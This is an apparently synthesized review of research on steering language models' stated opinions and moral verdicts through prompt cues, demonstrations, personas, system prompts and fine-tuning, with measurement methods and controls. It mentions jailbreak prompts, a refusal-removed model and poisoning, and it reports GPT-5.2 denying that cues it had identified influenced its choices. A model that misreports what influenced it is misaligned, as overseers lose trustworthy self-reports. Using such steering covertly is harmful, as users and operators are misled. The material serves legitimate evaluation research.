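# Steering language model opinions and ethical judgements through prompts and in-context examples

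## What it means to steer a model's opinions through its prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, whether a country should admit more immigrants, or whether it is ever right to help a sick parent die. The answer depends on both the model and the *prompt*, which is all the text the model receives before it replies. The prompt includes the question, any earlier messages, any documents the user has pasted in, and any hidden instructions from the company running the service. Steering a model's opinions through its prompt means changing this text so that the model answers differently, without changing the model itself.

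### Where an answer comes from

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness. The model computes these probabilities from the prompt and its *weights*, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. The model therefore has a distribution over possible answers rather than a single stored answer. If someone asks the same model the same question in a hundred new conversations, it may answer "no" eighty times and "yes" twenty times.

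*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift as the change from p(y | x), the probability of response y to question x, to p(y | x, c), the probability when some further text c comes before the question. The paper applies this definition to actions (which tool a model picks for a task) as well as to statements. It calls what shifts a "belief", but adds in a footnote that statements and actions need not match whatever the model represents internally. *Stated opinion* is the more cautious term for the position a model gives when asked, because it does not imply that the model holds a belief in the human sense.

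Prompts can steer a model's opinions because of how developers train models. In *pre-training*, the first phase, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of books, web pages and code. The next token depends on the kind of document, so to predict well the model has to use every hint in the text so far. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a prompt as conditioning in the sense of probability theory, meaning that it changes which continuations are likely. In one of the paper's examples, researchers in 2021 made a rudimentary assistant out of a purely predictive model by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The assistant was helpful in all fourteen, so the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

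*Post-training* is the further training that makes a model behave as an assistant without such scaffolding, and it strongly influences the model's default positions. It usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good responses to sample requests. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages, repeatedly sampling answers to 550 value-laden questions and using GPT-4o to label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Most of the change in the models' stances came from supervised fine-tuning, and it came early. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose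 by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same starting model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. Further training on ordinary preference data changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express much the same values.

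In the second stage, many developers use a *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have their own leanings. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with US opinion surveys. The models' opinions best matched those of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and Yang found no evidence that adding text to the prompt steered the models away from their biases.

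*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training gave three open chat models the default role of a helpful assistant but tied them to it only loosely. The models stayed in this role for coding and how-to questions, but emotional disclosures or questions about their own workings pulled them out of it, even though nobody had told them to play another character.

### One question, several levers

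In an invented example, a model's prompt contains only the question of whether a doctor may lie to a patient to spare them distress. The model answers yes 20 times in 100, and those answers are the *baseline*.

The smallest addition to a prompt that can steer an opinion is a *cue*, a short piece of text that favours one answer, such as "Most experienced physicians accept that a merciful lie can be right." If the model says yes 20 times in 100 without the cue and 35 times with it, the shift is 15 percentage points. A longer document can also favour one answer. For example, the user might paste in a chapter of a physician's memoir that defends such lies before asking the question.

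*Demonstrations* are worked question-and-answer examples, and a prompt that contains a few of them is called *few-shot*. They don't have to include any argument. For example, the prompt could put three questions before the one about the doctor, each answered "Yes": May a nurse hold back a bad test result until after a family wedding? May a son let his mother, who has dementia, go on thinking that her late husband is at work? May a surgeon describe poor odds as fair? The model may then continue the pattern when it answers the question about the doctor.

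A *system prompt* holds the instructions that a developer or operator (often a business that builds its product on someone else's model) sets before the user's first message. In a hospital's chatbot it might read: "Put the patient's peace of mind above full disclosure." In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) list short statements of character in the system prompt, under the line "You abide by the following principles", and leave the user's question unchanged. A system prompt can also assign a *persona*, a character or identity for the model to answer from, such as a village doctor in 1950.

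Many models write out a chain of thought before they reply. In *assigned reasoning*, the experimenter supplies this reasoning, either as an argument the model should use or as text inserted as if the model had already written it. For example, the argument might be that the patient cannot act on the news and that the news will bring only pain, so staying silent does no harm. Unlike a cue, which leaves the reasoning to the model, assigned reasoning provides most of it in advance and leaves the model to draw the conclusion.

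*Fine-tuning* leaves the prompt alone and changes the weights. A developer trains the model further on, say, a thousand dialogues in which an assistant approves of merciful lies, and afterwards the model says yes 60 times in 100 to the bare question. (The supervised stage of post-training is itself fine-tuning; when someone plants slanted material in training data on purpose, researchers speak of poisoning.)

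A prompt's effect ends when the cue is deleted and the model returns to 20, whereas the fine-tuned model stays at 60 whatever the prompt leaves out. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports tests of both methods on ten models. The fine-tuned models kept favouring the trained belief whether the system prompt was empty or a stock assistant one, in all 30 combinations of model and setting tested. Putting the same belief in the prompt also moved choices in all ten models, by 6.7 to 21.4 points with the most effective wording. Fine-tuning is generally the stronger tool, as Miehling and colleagues note, but it requires computing power and access to the weights, which most users lack, whereas anyone can write a prompt.

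### Opinions, verdicts and predictions

The doctor question calls for an *ethical judgement*, a verdict on whether an act is right or on which of two acts to choose. A related question, whether the law should require doctors to disclose a terminal diagnosis, calls for an *opinion* on a contested public matter. A third question, what share of patients who receive such a diagnosis will seek a second opinion within a month, calls for a *prediction*, which someone can check by counting.

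A shift in a model's forecast can be judged against the true figure. If a pasted document moves the forecast closer, the model has made good use of evidence, and if it moves the forecast away, the model has made a mistake. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use questions with known answers, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average. Contested opinions have no agreed answer to check against. Ethical judgements fall somewhere between, since nearly everyone agrees on some of them and hardly anyone on others. Most tests of models' ethics avoid this problem by checking whether a model's verdict matches the human one. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar consider this inadequate for models that give moral advice.

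Ethical judgements can also depend partly on facts. For example, whether a lie spares a patient distress is partly a factual question, and a cue about what experienced physicians think could count as evidence on it, so a model that changes its judgement in response is not obviously doing anything wrong.

This research grew out of opinion surveys. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), put 1,498 questions from Pew Research opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. They asked each question without added context, then repeated a contentious subset with text telling the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Democrats. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's views, but the gaps between well and badly represented groups remained. OpenAI's feedback-tuned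 models leaned towards liberal, educated and well-off respondents. Yang later found nearly the reverse on education in open reward models, so post-training does not always produce the same slant. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the commonsense action. In ambiguous cases most were uncertain, though a few, including GPT-4, had marked preferences, and some models' answers depended on how the question was worded. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) moved from surveying to steering. It used the ambiguous scenarios as a baseline and then had one model try to persuade another.

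### Three readings of a shift

Suppose a system prompt raises the model's "yes" answers from 20 in 100 to 70. The same increase could have three explanations. The model may be role-playing, writing what a paternalistic doctor would say and returning to "no" as soon as the user drops the role. It may have inferred which answer is expected, like a pupil who notices that every answer so far was B. Or its dispositions in that context may have changed, in which case it should also defend the lie when challenged and draft evasive letters to patients if asked.

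For historical characters, the evidence favours role-play over a change in belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as people like Darwin, who accepted things that science has since rejected. They examined the model's internal activity with a *truth probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce. A system prompt got the model to identify itself as the character every time, but the model's internal sorting of true from false changed little. It shifted slightly towards the character's views, with falsehoods the character would have accepted scoring consistently higher on the probe than those the character would have rejected. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may be tracking something other than belief, such as how likely a sentence is to appear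 in text.

A prompt's plausibility seems to matter too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. When a follow-up message invited the model to talk about itself, it almost always called itself Gemini. The paper points out that a model can treat a prompt as a true account of its situation or as an invitation to play along, and that an experimenter who assumes one or the other may be wrong.

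Guessing the wanted answer is a particular worry with moral questions, because models' training data includes many of the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. The philosopher Joshua May, who wrote a paper on the subject with researchers at Google DeepMind, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that a model can produce the right verdict without responding to the morally relevant reasons. He and his co-authors cite a case in which models gave substantially different and even opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply, which should not happen if a model has a settled disposition on the matter.

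A test by Smolin and Wilder, though not designed for steering, could help show whether a prompt has changed a model's dispositions or only taught it a pattern. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about the same uncertain fact and checked whether one hidden number, read as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons; weaker models were much less coherent. A prompt that changed a model's dispositions would move all the related answers together, while one that only taught it a pattern might move just one. However, all their cases have a fact of the matter, and we can't assume that answers to ethical questions, such as whether a merciful lie is acceptable, are as consistent with each other as answers to factual ones.

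More behavioural testing helps only up to a point, because models that behave alike can differ internally. Sturgeon and colleagues also compared fine-tuning that trains a written character into the weights with fine-tuning that produces *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly bad material makes a model broadly harmful. When an experimenter challenged their false claims, the character-trained Llama model stood by them 62% of the time and the misaligned one 56%. From the transcripts alone, the two would seem about equally convinced. But on the truth probe, where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the misaligned model's false claims had risen by 0.28 and the character-trained model's by 0.12.

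Which reading is correct matters a good deal for predicting what the model will do in the next conversation, though it makes little difference to a patient's family acting on the advice.

### Who writes the context

Operators write system prompts, which users often never see. Two hospitals could run the same model and give opposite advice about merciful lies because of one sentence in each system prompt. Users also add context when they paste in reports, articles and emails, usually to get a summary and without intending to change the model's views.

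Some text enters a model's prompt without anyone choosing it to steer the model's opinions. Memory features carry text from old sessions into new ones, and research agents (models that search the web and take notes over many steps) add to their own prompts as they work. Geng and colleagues tested the effects of reading and research, though not of memory features, on political questions with the leading models of 2025. After reading long texts by political authors, xAI's Grok 4 shifted its stated positions by 27.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5 by 13.5%, although nothing in the prompt asked either model to change its positions. Researching political topics had a weaker effect on the models' stated positions. GPT-5's moved by only 1.7%, but the actions it chose in related tasks moved by 9.9%, so an operator who checked for drift by asking the model its opinion would have missed most of it.

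## How a shift in opinion is measured

Comparing a model's answers with and without a cue is simple arithmetic, but the result is hard to interpret because trivial features of the question, such as which option comes first, also change the answers, sometimes more than the cue does.

### Shifts, odds and opposite pushes

Suppose the question about the doctor becomes a choice between telling the patient the diagnosis today (option A) and waiting until after a family wedding (option B). A researcher gives a model this choice 100 times with no cue, 100 times with a cue for A ("Most patients want to know at once") and 100 times with a matching cue for B ("Most patients would rather wait"). The last row of the table shows a different outcome for the B cue.

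| Prompt | Choose A | Choose B | Shift towards the cue's target | Steerability (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 50 | 50 | | |
| Cue for A | 70 | 30 | +20 points | +0.85 |
| Cue for B | 45 | 55 | +5 points | +0.20 |
| Cue for B, other outcome | 60 | 40 | −10 points | −0.41 |

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, define measures for this kind of design. Let f(d | cue) be the share of answers that pick option d when the prompt contains a given cue. The choice-rate shift is then

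shift(d) = f(d | cue for d) − f(d | no cue)

Steerability compares odds instead of shares. The odds of an option are the number of answers that pick it divided by the number that don't, so 70 against 30 gives odds of 2.33. Steerability is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds:

s(d) = ln odds(d | cue for d) − ln odds(d | no cue)

For the cue for A this is ln(70/30) − ln(50/50), or 0.85. Log-odds are useful because percentage points run out of room near 0 and 100. A cue that multiplies the odds by 2.33 takes a model from 50% to 70%, but it takes a model that starts at 90% only to about 95%. In points the second shift looks roughly a quarter as large, while in log-odds the two are equal. Points are still the better guide to how many decisions a cue would change. (If all the answers agree, the odds are infinite or zero, so Blandfort and colleagues add 0.5 to each count first.)

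Asymmetry is the difference between the two pushes:

Asym(A, B) = s(B) − s(A)

The difference here is 0.20 − 0.85 = −0.65, and the minus sign means the model moves more easily towards A. In a test without cues, the model would have appeared perfectly neutral.

A cue backfires when steerability is negative. If only 40 answers in 100 pick B after the cue for B, then s(B) = ln(40/60) − ln(50/50) = −0.41. With so few answers, this could be due to chance. By a two-proportion test, only the 20-point shift in the table clearly exceeds chance. The 10-point backfire would be significant with about 200 answers per prompt. Blandfort and colleagues, whose cues moved choices by 12 to 18 points on average, collected roughly 800 answers per prompt in their main task.

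### Averaging over wordings

A quirk in a single question may favour one answer. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deal with this by averaging over several versions of each question, a method they take from Scherrer and colleagues. In one of their dilemmas, a gang holds hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In a variant, the hostages are "your family".

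For every scenario x, one action a* breaks a moral rule (here, killing). Marginal Action Likelihood (MAL) is the probability of that action averaged over a set Z of question forms:

MAL(x) = (1/|Z|) × Σ p(a* | z(x)), summed over the forms z in Z

Sauter and Schirmer used three forms, such as picking a letter or repeating the preferred action. They presented each form with the actions in both orders and sampled ten answers per version, 60 in all. Contextual Preference Shift (CPS) subtracts the original scenario's average from the variant's:

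CPS(x) = MAL(variant of x) − MAL(x)

If a model chooses to kill the leader in 10%, 20% and 30% of answers under the three forms, its MAL is the average, 0.20. If those rates rise to 15%, 30% and 45% when the hostages are its family, MAL rises to 0.30, and CPS is the difference, 0.10. The average doesn't show how much the rates vary across the forms, since 0%, 0% and 60% would also give 0.20.

Sauter and Schirmer therefore also report the flip rate, which is the share of scenarios in which the favoured action changes, and the boundary mass, which is the share in which the original probability lies within a chosen distance of 0.5. A model with a high boundary mass can have a high flip rate even if its probabilities shift only slightly.

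Refusals complicate all these measures. Sauter and Schirmer score a question form as 0.5 when a model gives no valid answer to any sample of it. If a model that normally picks the rule-breaking action 10% of the time refuses every sample of one of the three forms, but only in the variant, its CPS rises by 0.13 with no shift in opinion. Most of the average shifts they found were between 0.05 and 0.15. But invalid answers made up less than 5% of the total for most of their models.

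Blandfort and colleagues discard invalid answers, which can remove much of the data. When they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to save men and the group of men was also the larger one, 51% of its responses were invalid. The valid responses are therefore weak evidence of what the model would choose in the discarded cases.

### What moves the Political Compass Test

Many studies of political opinion use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "All authority should be questioned." For each statement, the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree"; there is no neutral option. The website converts the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10.

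A model can get a political score on this test while ignoring the statements. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian range. The social axis has more than twice as many weighted items as the economic axis, so repeating one answer has a larger total effect there. The smallest model in the study scored exactly what the study's design would produce for a model that ignored the statements.

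Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, obtained 2,693 sets of scores from four small open models and fine-tuned versions of them. They varied the wording of the instructions and the decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Wording had a significant effect on both the economic and social scores in all four models, while the decoding settings hardly mattered.

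For each of four tasks, such as summarisation, Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one dataset of political text and, separately, on one of neutral text. Neutral training significantly moved the social score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and political training did so in 13. Each moved the economic score in 11. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on slanted articles and sees its score move therefore needs to compare it with a copy trained on neutral text before attributing the change to the slant. These counts show only whether a score moved, so political text might still move it further or more consistently in one direction.

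Irrelevant text in the prompt can have a similar effect. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, placed the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement and asked the model for an opinion in its own words. Six articles were about household objects, six about musical genres and six about US presidents. For each article, they combined ten question wordings with four "jailbreaks" (instructions meant to stop a model from refusing), which gave 40 complete sets of scores.

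The main model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal mechanism removed. The paragraphs about a table, a bottle, a cup and a plate each moved its economic score about one point to the right, while the one about Donald Trump moved it by 5.25 points. For comparison, the test's website placed Trump and Hillary Clinton about one point apart on economics in 2016. In one reply, the model answered as if it were a sink with no personal beliefs on moral matters.

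The size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Household objects had little effect on the two versions of Mistral 7B that D'Avenia and Basile tested. The standard Llama took no clear stance in about 35% of its replies. When it did take one, the altered Llama gave the same answer only 68% of the time.

Some researchers still defend the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it because the study needs millions of responses, which would be impractical to collect as open-ended text. It also cites a 2024 study by David Rozado, in which models' leanings pointed the same way across different questionnaires. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that a model leans left, but it helps less in measuring a shift of one point, because an unrelated paragraph, such as one about crockery, could also produce a shift of that size.

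Instead of a questionnaire, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. With that many motions, no single phrasing matters much, and taking every motion from a given period leaves researchers less room to favour certain topics.

### Labels, order and verdicts

Tests of ethical judgement have similar problems. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models such dilemmas and reported that the models shared many human preferences, such as saving more lives.

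Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B and then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it nearly always picked (B) or gave no valid answer.

A model that always picks the same label, such as (B), should show no preference between young and old, or between many and few, as long as each appears equally often under each label. But in Takemoto's data, the option that spared the larger group appeared about three times as often under "Case 1" as under "Case 2", so a habit of picking one label looked like a moral preference.

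Oh and Demberg rebuilt the dilemmas with balanced labels and repeated the test on four open models. Changing the labels alone altered 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers, 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's. They also varied the order of the options, the punctuation and the phrasing, for 16 formats in total. The 70B model gave the same answer in all 16 for only 12.6% of dilemmas, and the smaller models did so for at most 1.3%. Some of this variation is random, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6.

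Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That seems stronger than the evidence allows, because a model might weigh the victims to some extent even if a label changes its choice in close cases. In their test, Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets.

Larger models from 2024 and 2025 are steadier but still sensitive to the format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault in posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. When the models had to explain first, 22.8% of the verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%.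 When the prompt contained only the post, and a model judge sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, 55% of the verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt.

Repeating the standard prompt unchanged produced disagreement in 8.3% of cases on average, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. Comparing this rate with the format figures slightly overstates the effect of order, because the repeats covered all 2,939 posts, while the format figures come from 100 posts, a quarter from each category of blame. The smaller set overrepresents quarrels where nobody or everybody is at fault, and verdicts on those change most easily. Still, the sample alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 8% to 23%. Four models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts across formats, in 19.4% of cases.

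### Forced choices, open answers and actions

Forced choice is the easiest format to run and the best at detecting small shifts, because every answer is one of a few fixed options. With access to a model's probabilities, a researcher can get the probability of each option without sampling, as *Navigating the digital spectrum* does. But the format can't record a reply such as "it depends". Blandfort and colleagues had to remove the "unknown" option from one benchmark to get a choice between two groups, and they present their results as facts about forced choices, not as measurements of a model's values. Agree/disagree scales add acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) repeats part of its political testing with open answers.

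Open answers are closer to what users see, and they can show when a model gives no verdict. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts blaming only the poster fell from 38.2% under the standard prompt, which forced a choice, to 9.2% when the models received no instructions. On unaltered posts, 21% of the open answers contained no verdict.

A person or, usually, another model has to classify free-form replies before they can be analysed. D'Avenia and Basile compared their model judge with a human reader on 200 replies, and the two agreed on 91%, or 95.5% if "strongly agree" counted as "agree". Moral verdicts are harder to classify. When two people sorted 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free-form replies into five categories of blame, they agreed on only 66.1%, but on 88.7% when deciding only whether the poster was at fault. Some of the 55% disagreement with the standard prompt must therefore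 come from the classification.

A judge can also introduce a false shift. If a cue makes a model write more bluntly, the judge may score "agree" as "strongly agree" although the position hasn't changed. It therefore makes sense to check the judge separately on replies with and without the cue. D'Avenia and Basile made sure their 200 replies covered every type of added paragraph.

Tool-use choices record what a model does while carrying out a task. They can reveal shifts in opinion that don't appear in its statements, as they did with GPT-5 in the experiments by Geng and colleagues, but they are harder to interpret. If a model researching immigration queries a campaign group's database instead of the government's, it may have come to favour the group's view, or it may have picked the first database on the list. The experimenter also has to decide in advance which tool represents which opinion.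 Because choosing between two tools is still a forced choice, the experimenter has to control their order and names as carefully as the labels in a moral dilemma.

### Controls for a sound study

The simplest control is to run the baseline twice. Blandfort and colleagues repeated their baselines for models without reasoning and found an average drift of 1.1 percentage points on their main task and 1.7 on a benchmark of social bias, with a maximum of 5.2. A two-point shift in a single condition would therefore be weak evidence that a prompt had changed a model's answers.

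Each option should also appear equally often in each position and under each label. Otherwise, a preference for the label "(B)" can be mistaken for a preference for the option it marks. Balancing removes this error from the average, but the model may still ignore what the options say. A model that always picks (B) will score exactly 50% on a balanced test and appear to have no preference, so researchers should also report how often the model picks each label.

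Paraphrasing a cue tests whether its effect depends on its meaning or its exact words. Blandfort and colleagues wrote ten variants of one cue, with changes such as capital letters, typos and synonyms. The direction of the effect mostly held, including in GPT-5.2, where the cue backfired, but the size could vary a good deal. When asked to save the old, Llama 3.3 70B still saved the young in 0.1% to 28.7% of trials, depending on the wording.

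Measuring a shift in opinion requires matched cues for two opposing answers, A and B. If a model moves towards A after a cue for A, it may have followed the cue, or it may move towards A whenever the prompt gets longer. A cue for B with the same structure distinguishes the two explanations, because the model should move towards B only if it is following the cue.

Irrelevant text of equal length can serve as a similar control. Blandfort and colleagues compared a cue about whom people in a survey preferred to save with one of the same length about which group listens to more jazz. Most models reacted much more to the survey cue, but Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning reacted more to the jazz cue, shifting by about 2.9 in log-odds, compared with 1.6 for the survey cue. Length matters more when the added text is a whole document. D'Avenia and Basile's baseline prompt contained no paragraph, so part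 of the rightward shift after the paragraphs about the table and the bottle could come from having any extra text in the prompt.

A study that tests many cues will find some effects by chance. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a hundred cues with no effect would yield about five significant results. Blandfort and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values of all m tests, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts only the results with the k smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%. D'Avenia and Basile compared 18 paragraphs with the baseline on each axis and used a stricter version that allows for any dependence between the tests. The cup paragraph seemed to make their main model 0.4 points more authoritarian (p = 0.02), which would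 have been significant in a single test but was not after the correction.

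## Experiments with cues, arguments and documents in the prompt

Much of the text that can steer a model comes in forms other than instructions and worked examples, such as a user's stated preference, a cited survey, a story, a counterargument or a pasted-in book. Researchers have tested such text at lengths from one sentence to 80,000 words.

### One sentence, pushed both ways

The most thorough test of short cues is the 2026 audit by Blandfort and colleagues, which paired each cue with a matching one favouring the opposite option. They tested one model from each of five families (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast), with and without reasoning.

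In the main task, called triage, the model chooses which of two groups to save from death. Each group has one to ten people, and the two differ in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. The second task uses questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Each question describes a scene, such as a grandmother and her grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, and asks something the scene leaves open, such as which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The third task uses everyday conflicts from DailyDilemmas, such as whether an injured footballer should play a decisive match. There the cues favoured a value, such as courage, rather than a group of people.

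The table gives results for the seven types of cue. Six are single sentences, and the other is a set of three demonstrations, included for comparison.

| Cue | What the prompt adds | Average shift, triage (points) | Backfires, triage | Backfires, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Three answered questions that favour the group | 21.1 | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Role-play | "You are" a member of the group | 18.8 | 5.0% | 27.8% |
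| Virtue appeal | A helpful, thoughtful AI would favour the group | 16.2 | 31.4% | 14.3% |
| Emotional appeal | The user would be really happy | 15.6 | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| User preference | The user would personally choose the group | 15.6 | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| Survey | People in a recent survey preferred the group | 10.7 | 30.9% | 1.8% |
| Hearsay | The user thinks they heard that people prefer it | 6.7 | 37.5% | 21.2% |

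The average shifts measure only the size of each effect, so a ten-point shift counts the same whether it is in the cue's intended direction or the opposite one. The backfire columns give the share of statistically significant effects that were in the opposite direction.

Across all seven cues, the average shift was 15.0 points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Re-running the baselines changed the answers by no more than 2.5 points on average. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one of two age groups in 47% of its answers to a set of BBQ questions. Adding a sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour changed that figure to 95% or 2%, depending on which group it named.

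Hidden asymmetries were common. Blandfort and colleagues looked at the conditions where a model's uncued answers were statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The two opposite cues had significantly different effects in 44.4% of these conditions on triage, 39.3% on BBQ and 8.8% on DailyDilemmas. The triage figure is solid because it comes from 135 conditions and barely changes after correction for multiple testing. The BBQ figure comes from only 28 conditions and drops to 28.6% after correction. An even split means less on DailyDilemmas, since the two options stand for different values rather than interchangeable groups.

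Grok without reasoning had no detectable preference between saving men and saving women. This did not change when the system prompt identified it as male, but when the prompt identified it as female, it saved the women in 99% of cases.

On BBQ questions about unflattering traits, cues weakened the stereotype about low-income people more than they strengthened it. Without these cues, the models picked the low-income person 68% of the time. Cues towards the high-income person lowered this to 49%, while cues towards the low-income person raised it only to 71%.

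### Pushes that go the wrong way

On triage, 17.7% of significant effects backfired, compared with 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. The rates differed widely between models. Without reasoning, about three quarters of GPT-5.2's significant effects backfired on both triage and BBQ, compared with no more than about 3% of DeepSeek's. The type of cue is a poor predictor of backfiring. As the table shows, surveys backfired often on triage and hardly ever on BBQ, while role-play showed the opposite pattern.

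Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose to save the old over the young in 42% of its answers when the prompt had no cue. This fell to 11% when the user said they would prefer to save the young, but it also fell, to 26%, when the user said they would prefer to save the old. Testing only the first cue would therefore have given the false impression that GPT-5.2 follows users' preferences.

When cues backfired on triage, the models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness. For instance, a model might reject as discriminatory a survey that favours Americans, and then save nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans. Fairness explains backfiring less well on BBQ, where only about 5% of DeepSeek's backfiring answers included such reasoning. On triage, cues that pushed against a model's existing preference backfired twice as often as cues that pushed with it (26.1% against 13.1%), which makes it harder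 to correct a bias by adding a sentence to the prompt.

Blandfort and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2, without reasoning, on a few prompts that resemble real deployments. In one, the model decided which queue of visa applicants to process first. It chose applicants affiliated with a Christian parish over those affiliated with an Islamic centre 89% of the time. A note that the office had usually put the parish group first cut this to 11%, while a note that it had usually put the Islamic centre group first raised it to 98%. Both notes only described past practice, yet the model mostly chose the group that the office had usually put second. The pilot was small, with results pooled from 35 comparisons, and it tested only one model.

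Persuasive cues can also backfire in less artificial material. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added such cues to the Reddit posts in their study of blame. When an added line had the poster justify their own conduct, the models often blamed the poster more. They also blamed the poster more when the poster admitted that the behaviour was part of a pattern, which seems reasonable because a pattern is relevant to blame.

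After some of the triage and BBQ choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and, if so, whether it had affected its choice. In 78% of the backfire trials, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. This result comes almost entirely from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which accounted for 5,100 of the 5,200 trials. DeepSeek accounted for the other 100 and acknowledged the effect in 92% of them.

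Many of the denials may also have been true. The researchers counted a trial as a backfire if its condition had shifted the wrong way overall, even if the model would have given the same answer anyway. In one example, the prompt contained hearsay in favour of the elderly, and GPT-5.2 chose to save three young people over two old ones. Its explanation was that the hearsay hadn't mattered and that it had simply saved more lives. This was probably true, since it picks the larger group more than 95% of the time in age questions without any cue. A shift shows up only across many answers, so a report about a single answer can't reveal it.

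This objection doesn't apply to one of the probe's comparisons. On BBQ, GPT-5.2 reported being affected in 79% of trials from conditions where it had followed the cue, but in only 25% of trials from conditions where it had overreacted and moved against it.

### What reasoning weakens and what it strengthens

Reasoning before answering mostly made models harder to steer on triage, where steerability in response to user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play fell by 65% on average. On BBQ, the effects of these cues fell by only 5 to 26% and several other cues became stronger, so three of the four models tested with and without reasoning were more steerable overall with it.

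With reasoning, the effect of the three demonstrations in log-odds rose by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ. The average effect over all triage conditions, half of them with reasoning, was 1.51. If the 223% compares simple averages, the effect was roughly 0.7 without reasoning and 2.3 with it, which means the demonstrations went from doubling the odds of the favoured answer to multiplying them by about ten.

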